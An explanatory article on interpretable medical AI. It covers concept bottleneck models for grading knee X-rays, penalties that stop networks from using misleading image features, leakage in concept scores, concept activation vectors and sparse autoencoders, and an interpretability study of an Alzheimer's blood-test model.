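Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The ordinary network was more accurate on birds. Knees may be an especially favourable case because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade.

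To test corrections, the researchers replaced the model's concept scores with the radiologists' recorded labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when they replaced all ten scores, probably because its second stage had learned from the radiologists' labels. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two models.

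No radiologist took part in this test, and the recorded labels may make corrections look more useful than they would be in a clinic. For most concepts, radiologists had examined only people with a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit, and the researchers set the labels to zero for everyone else. The labels partly reflect the severity grade, so replacing a score with a label can give the model information about the grade it is supposed to predict.

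People also miss many of the errors they could correct. In the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, participants who could change concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected ones and 5% of the correct ones. In the email experiment, the figures were 22% and 9%. Radiologists reading knee X-rays would probably catch more errors than these members of the public did.

*KneeFS-Net* (2026) describes a network with 0.8 million parameters that graded knee X-rays as well as networks 9 to 35 times its size. On 826 knees from the same data source, the small network matched the reference grade for 70.3% and was off by more than one grade for only 2.8%. A radiologist who disagrees with one of these grades would still want to know whether the network had missed something in the image or given something too much weight.

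### From one knee to every knee

When the radiologist changes a narrowing score from 0 to 2, she corrects one patient's grade. The network doesn't change, so it may make the same mistake on the next knee. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from such corrections.

If the second stage is a weighted sum, she could change the model for everyone by reducing the weight on narrowing from 0.8 to 0.6, much as physicians edited the curves of additive models. This would help if the model gave narrowing too much importance, but not if the first stage failed to detect it. That error comes from millions of weights that nobody can sensibly edit by hand, so someone would have to retrain the network.

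A network can be retrained on edited images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that makes altered copies of chest X-rays. Training on real scans and their altered copies made diagnostic networks rely less on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. It also made them more accurate, including on X-rays from other collections.

### Training a network to ignore the wrong evidence

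A developer can also use an expert's feedback on explanations during training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) proposed penalising a network for relying on parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) gives the quantity to minimise:

prediction error + λ₁ Σ (*A* × gradient)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first sum covers every pixel of every training image. *A* is 1 for pixels that an expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, so the second term is large if the network responds to irrelevant pixels. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights, θ. The method does not reward large gradients in relevant areas, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

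Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried this idea on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the images of harmless lesions showed a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, but no images of cancers did. An ordinary network learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was harmless, which could be fatal for a patient with a plaster next to a melanoma.

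The researchers located the patches automatically by their colour and penalised the network for giving them any importance. Instead of gradients, they measured importance by splitting the network's output into a part due to the patch and a part due to everything else. They then tested the networks on images without patches:

| Training method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 |
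| Ordinary training without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on gradients | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Penalty on the patch's importance | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The new penalty improved F1, but leaving out the patched images achieved more than half of that improvement. This would not be possible if nearly every image contained something misleading. The older gradient penalty made the network much worse, although the researchers lacked the computer memory to search widely for its best settings. Their patch finder identified patches by colours unlike typical white skin, so it would need a different rule for patients with darker skin.

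In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) applied a similar penalty to chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease. They took the most highlighted half of each heat map and penalised the share of it that fell outside the boxes. Across seven diseases, median accuracy stayed about the same. As they strengthened the penalty, more of the total highlighting fell inside the boxes, but the heat maps missed more boxes altogether, and accuracy varied more from model to model.

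If a network has learned to produce heat maps that fit the boxes, a heat map that fits is weak evidence that it reasons better. Rieger's test on images without patches is more convincing because it checks whether the network can still recognise cancer without that misleading clue.

### Scores that contain more than their names suggest

Concept bottleneck models have a fault of their own, called leakage. A score may carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after, and the second stage may use that information.

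*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the right answer to both was always no. A model that used only those answers would have been right half the time, but this one was right 69% of the time.

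The extra information was in the scores' exact values. A score for "is a 4" measures how much a digit resembles a 4, and some digits resemble a 4 more than others do. The second stage could use these small differences to help tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers had trained the stages one after the other, so the first stage had learned nothing about odd and even numbers.

Because of leakage, correcting a concept score can make the predicted grade less accurate. Koh and colleagues left cysts out of their concepts because very few knees had them. Suppose a jointly trained network learned to associate cysts with severe disease. It might score narrowing at 1.3 instead of 1 whenever it detected a cyst, which would add 0.24 to the severity in the simplified formula. A radiologist who saw that the true narrowing was 1 would correct the score and unknowingly remove the effect of the cyst.

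Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models on pictures of simple shapes. Both identified every concept and gave the right final answer essentially every time, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have distinguished them. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model remained perfect, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. Its scores had been on the correct side of the yes/no threshold, but its second stage had relied on their exact values.

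### How researchers detect leakage

If correcting the concepts makes the answers worse, as in this example, the model probably leaks. But a model can leak and still pass this test. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the second predicts the final answer better, the scores contain information about the answer that the true labels don't.

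Parisini and colleagues measure the extra information directly, with a score for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

*H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the final answer, *y*. *I*(*c*, *y*) is how much knowing the true concept value, *c*, reduces this uncertainty, and *I*(*ĉ*, *y*) is how much knowing the model's score, *ĉ*, reduces it. For example, if the true narrowing label removes 40% of the uncertainty about a knee's grade and the model's score removes 55%, the leakage is 0.15. A second measure compares how much the concepts reveal about each other.

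Across eight datasets, models with higher leakage tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers corrected their concepts, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

A leakage score near zero can be falsely reassuring. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the grade from the image instead of from its concepts. A radiologist could read that model's concept scores but could not tell from them how it had reached the grade.

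### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage. In experiments with deliberately useless concepts, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are useless. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage if the two stages also learn independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. Rounding also discards real differences of degree, although a knee model could round to whole grades instead.

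Other remedies address the causes of leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that it increased when important concepts were missing, the concept scores could hold more detail than the labels, training put too little weight on the concepts, or the second stage was too simple for the task. The last cause is a problem for anyone who wants a readable model, because a weighted sum is the easiest second stage to understand. If the true relationship is more complicated, joint training may encode the missing complexity in the concept scores.

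Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model an extra, unlabelled score, hoping it would capture a missing concept. It did not reliably do so, and the labelled scores still leaked information.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits how much information the concept scores can carry. In tests with recorded labels, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more concepts. Models with yes-or-no scores also reached high accuracy after many corrections, but started much lower and improved more slowly at first.

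Some designs accept leakage in return for accuracy. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these richer representations tend to leak more. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed up to 90% of the labelled concepts and the accuracy of such a model on bird species hardly changed. Its predictions can't have depended much on those concepts.

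*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models become much less accurate under stricter designs, which let them use only their named concepts. Letting a model use other information may be worthwhile in a bird app for the extra accuracy, but it probably isn't for a radiologist who has to correct a score and rely on the new grade.

### Who labels the concepts?

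A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for its training images, and paying experts to provide them is expensive. Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra cost may be low if a doctor has to examine the images anyway. Cheaper labels may be less reliable. Members of the public labeled the concepts in the bird photographs and often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The researchers therefore gave every bird of a species the same labels, even though males, females and young birds can look different.

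Some newer models don't use human labels. A language model suggests concepts for the task, and a second model that links text to images scores how well each concept fits a picture. This saves a lot of work, but Parisini and colleagues expect these scores to leak too. They recommend testing the method on data that people have already labelled.

They also suggest checking, before training any image network, whether the final answer can be predicted from the true concept labels. If even a complicated model can't predict it, the concepts are not enough. If nobody can supply better ones, they advise against using a concept-based model for that task.

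### Looking for concepts in an ordinary network

Hospitals may already have an accurate network that nobody designed around concepts. In 2018, Been Kim, later one of Koh's co-authors, and her colleagues proposed concept activation vectors as a way to look for concepts inside such a network. To look for bone spurs, a researcher would:

1. Collect some X-rays with bone spurs and some without.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each image.
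3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction that points from "no spur" to "spur" is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. Measure how much the predicted severity changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.

For activations *a*, the last step calculates ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*, where *h* is the part of the network from that layer to the output. A positive result means that moving the activations towards "spur" raises the predicted severity for that knee.

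Koh and colleagues tried the first three steps on their ordinary knee network. The concepts they recovered had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' labels, compared with 0.84 for the concept bottleneck models. The classifier shows only that a layer contains information about a concept. The fourth step gives some evidence that the network uses that information, but moving the activations in one direction may change several related concepts. Koh and colleagues therefore see no clear way to correct one concept in such a network without changing others.

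Looking for concepts can still expose a bad shortcut. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a general-purpose model that had to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the most influential concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Like the word "portable" on earlier X-rays, wires are a sign that doctors already thought the patient was ill.

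With concept activation vectors, a researcher has to choose the concepts in advance, so she may miss something the network has learned that she didn't think of. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time:

*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

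Each *d* is a pattern in the activations, and each *z* is the strength of that pattern for one input. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A person then looks at the inputs for which a pattern is strong and tries to identify what they have in common. The result is a hypothesis about what the pattern represents, which still needs testing.

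### Learning about Alzheimer's disease from a model

Scientists may want to understand an accurate model because it might rely on something they don't know. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting models, tries to learn from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in blood samples. The model, Pleiades, comes from the company Prima Mente. It has 7 billion parameters and analyses fragments of DNA that cells have released into the blood.

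The researchers expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. They first trained simple classifiers on Pleiades' activations and found that the activations contained accurate information about both methylation and the length of the DNA fragments. This didn't show which of the two the model used to detect the disease. They then used a sparse autoencoder and found nine patterns that accounted for most of the model's ability to recognise Alzheimer's, all closely related to fragment length.

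To test this reading, the researchers built a much simpler model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 possible features. They kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and used them in a logistic regression. With so many features and so few people, some could have looked useful by chance, so the team tested the model on 25 people from a separate study.

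| Features in the simple model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The model based on fragment length did better than chance on people it was not trained on, which supports the idea that length carries a useful signal. The intervals are wide and overlap, so it is unclear whether length is better than methylation. The full model, with all three feature types, did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it was probably not just detecting brain damage in general.

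This check was independent of the training data, but the same team carried it out. It also tested whether fragment length can predict Alzheimer's, rather than whether Pleiades relies on it. Goodfire acknowledges that length might be related to something other than the disease. For example, fragment lengths might differ if clinics handled blood from patients and healthy volunteers differently.

Researchers could test that possibility by having another laboratory process new samples from both groups in the same way, without knowing who had Alzheimer's. They would need longitudinal studies, which follow people over time, to find out whether fragment lengths change before symptoms appear. If they do, they would be more useful for early diagnosis. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is conducting longitudinal studies.
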